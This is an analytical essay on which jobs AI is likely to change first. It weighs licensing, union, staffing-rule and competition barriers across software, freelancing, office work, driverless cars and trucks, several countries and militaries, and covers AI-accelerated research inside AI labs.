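The fastest forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, and that work faces almost none of the barriers described so far. AI companies are private, few of their researchers are likely to have a union contract, and nobody needs a licence to train a model. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a basic difference between the fast and slow scenarios. In *AI 2027*, companies develop superhuman AI in relative isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress depends on repeated contact with real users, so slow adoption in offices and hospitals slows development too.

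Patel's evidence favours the laboratory view for now. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably caused most of this acceleration. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company could make these changes without first getting anyone to agree to a staffing rule.

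The laboratory view still needs an explanation of how faster research turns into useful work elsewhere. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything and cannot, for instance, replace a video editor, but expects improvements in AI research to produce more general abilities, as earlier advances did. Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could make the comparison with earlier technologies obsolete, but doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work.

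For protected jobs, both could be right. Suppose that AI can do every office task by the end of 2030, as Patel's forecast implies, and that a city stopped hiring clerks at the end of 2026 and promised not to dismiss any. With 6% annual attrition, 78% of the clerks would still have their jobs then. Forecasters would see a complete transformation if they looked only at AI's abilities, and very little change if they looked only at the city's payroll.

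New laws could still slow AI research by restricting its physical inputs, such as data centers. According to Chueri and Törnberg, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centers. How much such a law would slow research depends on whether AI can improve itself many times over with a fixed amount of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks this is more likely than not, in which case the existing data centers might be enough. Erdil thinks it more likely that progress will keep requiring more hardware. A moratorium would then delay progress, as would an ordinary shortage of power lines or building permits.

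## Where is AI likely to change work first?

AI has changed work fastest inside the companies that build it, where the people who make the software also use it and need nobody else's approval. Few workplaces are that free. Machines in the earlier cases usually spread soonest where several of these five conditions held:

- Anyone may do the task. No licence reserves it, and no rule demands a licence holder's signature.
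- The employer decides how many people the job needs, without a staffing rule in a law or contract.
- Customers can leave for a faster or cheaper supplier, as Indian bank customers did in the 1990s.
- New entrants can start without an existing workforce to protect.
- The output can cross borders. A rule made in one country cannot stop a foreign supplier from doing the work differently and sending the result as a file.

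The table scores eight kinds of work, with one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly". The scores are based on judgment and give each condition equal weight, so a half-point difference means little.

| Work | Open to anyone | Free staffing | Customers can switch | New entrants | Crosses borders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
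| Freelance design and writing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Call centers for private firms | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| American taxis and trucks | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| American radiology | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | 2 |
| Atlantic coast container ports | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | 1.5 |
| American public schools | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | 1 |
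| Permit offices in New York State | Partly | No | No | No | No | 0.5 |

A high score means only that there are few barriers to adopting a machine that can do the work. A restaurant would score 4, even though a chatbot can't do physical tasks such as carrying plates.

### How well the scores match actual use

Programming is the largest use of Anthropic's Claude models. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified a million conversations, mostly from August 2025, and found that 36% involved computer and mathematical tasks. Businesses that connected Claude directly to their own software handed over whole tasks in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the chat product.

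The US Census Bureau's business survey shows a similar ranking. In August 2025 about one in four firms in the information industry, which includes software publishers, used AI to produce goods or services. In hotels and restaurants the rate was roughly a tenth of that, although few of their workers have a licence or a union contract.

Two industries fit the table less well. Business and financial tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude conversations, even though American banks have almost no unions. Appel and colleagues suggest this is partly because AI needs information that many firms keep scattered across old systems, and bringing it together is expensive. Educational tasks made up 12%, although teachers have licences and strong unions. The count doesn't separate teachers from students, and either can ask for help with a worksheet without any change to the school's staffing.

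Differences in AI use between countries follow income more closely than job protection. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6 and South Korea 3.7, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Within the United States, Washington, DC, led with 3.8, even though the federal government is its largest employer. These figures are more than a year old and cover only Claude, which is especially popular with programmers.

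### Research inside the laboratories

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its own agents finished, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models.

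*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but a research manager with that preference could act on it, while a port manager on the Atlantic coast would first face a review of up to seven months.

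OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. People also still chose the research priorities.

How much this speeds up AI development is less certain. The estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled has a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

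### Freelance projects

Freelancers who work online have even less protection than programmers at a large company. They have no employer to bargain with, and a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how much online freelance work AI can do. It gives AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as product designs, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

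The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice what Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored.

A client gains by trying AI first if

p × F > c

where p is the chance of an acceptable result, F is the freelancer's fee, and c is the cost of running the AI and checking its work. Suppose c is $35. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first pays only for projects worth more than $1,400. At 41.3% it pays for anything above about $85. A client who can't tell good work from bad will get less out of this, and the index leaves out projects that need a lot of discussion with the client.

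Clients had begun switching to AI long before it reached these scores. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings on one large freelance platform for writing, coding and other work exposed to automation fell 21% relative to postings for manual work.

### The missing office jobs

Most office workers at private companies have neither a licence nor a union, so the conditions predict that AI will reduce office employment early. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US reported a gap that fits this prediction. RAISE US is a non-profit that trains workers for an AI economy and is backed by two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

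*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer people, rather than because workers lost their jobs. In industries that use a lot of AI, entry-level postings in the year to June 2026 were 3% to 8% below their average since 2021, while entry-level postings across the whole economy barely changed.

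The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the gap. The timing supports their caution, since in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs. The gap would disappear if, even without AI, white-collar employment growth had been about 0.7 percentage points a year lower than the earlier trend. The fall in entry-level postings is better evidence because the comparison is between industries that faced the same interest rates, though industries that use a lot of AI may also have over-hired the most.

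Layoff announcements are similarly uncertain evidence. American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) adds that New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and that no company has said yes. Companies have some reason to tell investors that AI caused their cuts, but little reason to tell a state labor department. California will require such disclosures from July 2027, which may produce better data.

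### Driverless cars

Driverless vehicles allow a more direct test, because the same car is subject to different rules in different states. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The cities are in Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Tennessee and Texas.

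California has by far the most rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, out of more than half a million a week nationwide. San Francisco has over 1,200 of the cars and Los Angeles over 900, according to Bloomberg estimates in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*

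Elsewhere, drivers have kept the cars out. The governor of Massachusetts had planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the clause in spring 2026 after labor leaders objected, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In October, drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge, where groups also testified about safety and economic risks (Petersen 2026, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

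New York State has let companies test autonomous cars only with a trained person at the wheel. In February 2026 Governor Hochul withdrew a proposal to permit commercial driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. The Transport Workers Union, which represents the city's subway and bus workers, had campaigned against driverless taxis, even though few of its members drive cabs.

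Minneapolis has considered a compromise that would allow autonomous vehicles if each carried a safety monitor paid at least the minimum wage, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting drivers' jobs was a bigger motive than safety.

A rule requiring a monitor in every car would probably stop Waymo's service. The California figures imply about 24 rides a day per car. Monitors paid $16 an hour for 20 hours a day would cost $320 per car, or about $13 a ride. Waymo would then be paying for a person in the car as well as the sensors and software, much as railways once paid for firemen on diesel engines.

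The legal starting point matters more to this pattern than union strength, since California's share of workers in unions is well above the national average. California's agencies already had the power to approve driverless cars, so opponents had to get a new law passed to stop them. In Massachusetts and New York, supporters needed the new law, so drivers were protected as long as the legislature did nothing. Much office work is like the California case because private companies can use AI for it without a change in the law. For tasks the law reserves for certain workers, the law would have to change first, as in Massachusetts.

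Safety problems have also limited driverless cars, including where unions failed to. In 2023 California suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Cruise's owner later closed the service. Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews and driven into construction zones, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the cars also drew public scrutiny in San Francisco after they malfunctioned during a power outage and added to traffic jams on the Fourth of July.

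On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The cars seem to be good at avoiding collisions but bad at handling unusual scenes that a human driver would understand. The freeway ban covers only part of the service, and Waymo can presumably end it by fixing the problem, but improving the cars would not remove a rule that exists to protect drivers' jobs.

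### Driverless trucks

Trucks have followed the same legal pattern. Texas has allowed vehicles without drivers since 2017 and bars its cities from adding their own rules. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer, not a union or regulator, asked it to.

A federal rule written for human drivers was also an obstacle. It requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning triangles on the road, which a driverless truck can't do. Regulators took until October 2025 to give Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights instead.

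California long kept heavy driverless trucks off its roads. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, twice got the legislature to pass bills requiring a human operator in them, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bills in 2023 and 2024. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. California began allowing tests in April 2026, according to Herger (2026), in *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*, and the Teamsters sued in August. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits days later.

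Press accounts of the lawsuit differ on how many jobs the union believes are at risk. Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives 200,000, while Bonk's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) gives 400,000. Job losses on either scale would take many years. Kodiak said in September that it was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026 and had completed 93% of its safety case, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

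### How countries differ

India's government has gone further than any American state in opposing driverless cars. In 2023 Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, said he would never allow them because they would take jobs from drivers. He put the number of drivers at seven to eight million. For now, India loses little by refusing the cars, because they are expensive and a hired driver earns a few hundred dollars a month. India's first objections to office computers also did it little harm, for similar reasons.

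By contrast, Indian software companies sell to foreign clients who can go elsewhere, and no minister can stop their competitors from using AI. Appel and colleagues report that more than half of India's Claude use was for coding, compared with about a third worldwide.

China lets companies adopt AI but makes it expensive to dismiss people because of it. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities published in December 2025, a company replaced manual map-data collection with AI and dismissed an employee who did that work. The company relied on a rule that allows dismissal after a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice and so didn't qualify as such a change. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in a case reported in 2026, about a worker who refused a lower-paid post after AI took over his tasks.

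Normal severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal costs twice that. Unlawfully dismissing someone after ten years would cost 20 months' pay instead of ten. If the AI system costs much less than the worker, the company recovers the extra ten months' pay within about a year. The rulings make replacement slower and fairer to the employee, but they probably won't stop it where the savings are large. Employers can also leave vacant posts unfilled, which the rulings don't address.

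AI may change government services in the Gulf states quickly without much change in the number of citizens on the payroll, even though most employed citizens in countries such as Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates work for the state. Public jobs there distribute oil income much as Italy's distributed northern taxes. Abu Dhabi plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on digital government between 2025 and 2027, and aims to automate all its processes. It also expects the plan to create more than 5,000 jobs, which is compatible with automation if the government can afford both the software and the staff. Many of the workers whom AI could replace are foreigners on temporary visas, who cannot vote or form a powerful lobby.

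In poor countries, there is often nobody to do a task if a machine doesn't do it. Malawi has fewer than one doctor for every 10,000 people, so a rule reserving a task for doctors would leave most of it undone. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening for people aged 15 and over.

AI has also helped health workers who are not doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who train for fewer years than doctors, provide much of the care. Those with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although patients did not report significantly better outcomes. But the low use of Claude in Nigeria and India suggests that poor countries may not overtake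 rich ones in general, because even where professional barriers are weak, people still need electricity, data and money for subscriptions.

### Armies as public employers

An army is likely to adopt AI faster than a permit office because a foreign rival can defeat it. Both are public employers with secure jobs, strict hierarchy and no customers. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, bought more than a million small attack drones in 2024 and began to fit some with software that steers them over the last stretch when the enemy jams the radio link. Delay there means losing lives and territory, so politicians have a much stronger reason to overrule anyone who objects.

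Without a war that threatens the country, armed forces behave more like other agencies. Trained pilots landed the US Air Force's large drones by remote control, and the service first landed a Reaper automatically in 2018. The Army, which used enlisted operators instead of pilots, already had automatic landing on its similar Gray Eagle. It had no drone pilots to replace, much as a new metro line has no drivers to replace.

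Congress also protects civilian jobs in the military. Federal law requires government employees to do at least half of military depot maintenance, measured by spending. If software let contractors do the repairs more cheaply, the military would soon reach the limit on how much work it could give them. AI will therefore probably spread sooner in targeting, intelligence and drones than in depots and base offices, even though the Defense Department pays for all of them.

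### AI that employers did not choose

The five conditions have the most difficulty explaining why many people use AI in workplaces that never adopted it. In 2025 about 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, but only 9.7% of firms in the Census survey used it to produce goods or services. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ many people but count once, and because firms were asked a narrower question. But in the *Work Trend Index* (2024), a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of AI users said they brought their own tools to work, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks.

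The conditions are therefore a poor guide to who uses AI, which depends more on whether the work involves reading and writing, but they should better predict where AI changes the number of jobs. A clerk who secretly saves an hour a day can take longer breaks or clear the backlog, but the manager can't leave a post empty because of savings nobody has reported. Employees have a good reason to hide the savings if they expect a colleague to lose their job as a result, and a promise of no dismissals might encourage them to report them.

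The limits on private use will also matter more as AI moves from answering questions to completing whole tasks. An agent that processes a permit needs access to the city's records and the authority to issue a decision, and a clerk cannot give it either without the employer's agreement.
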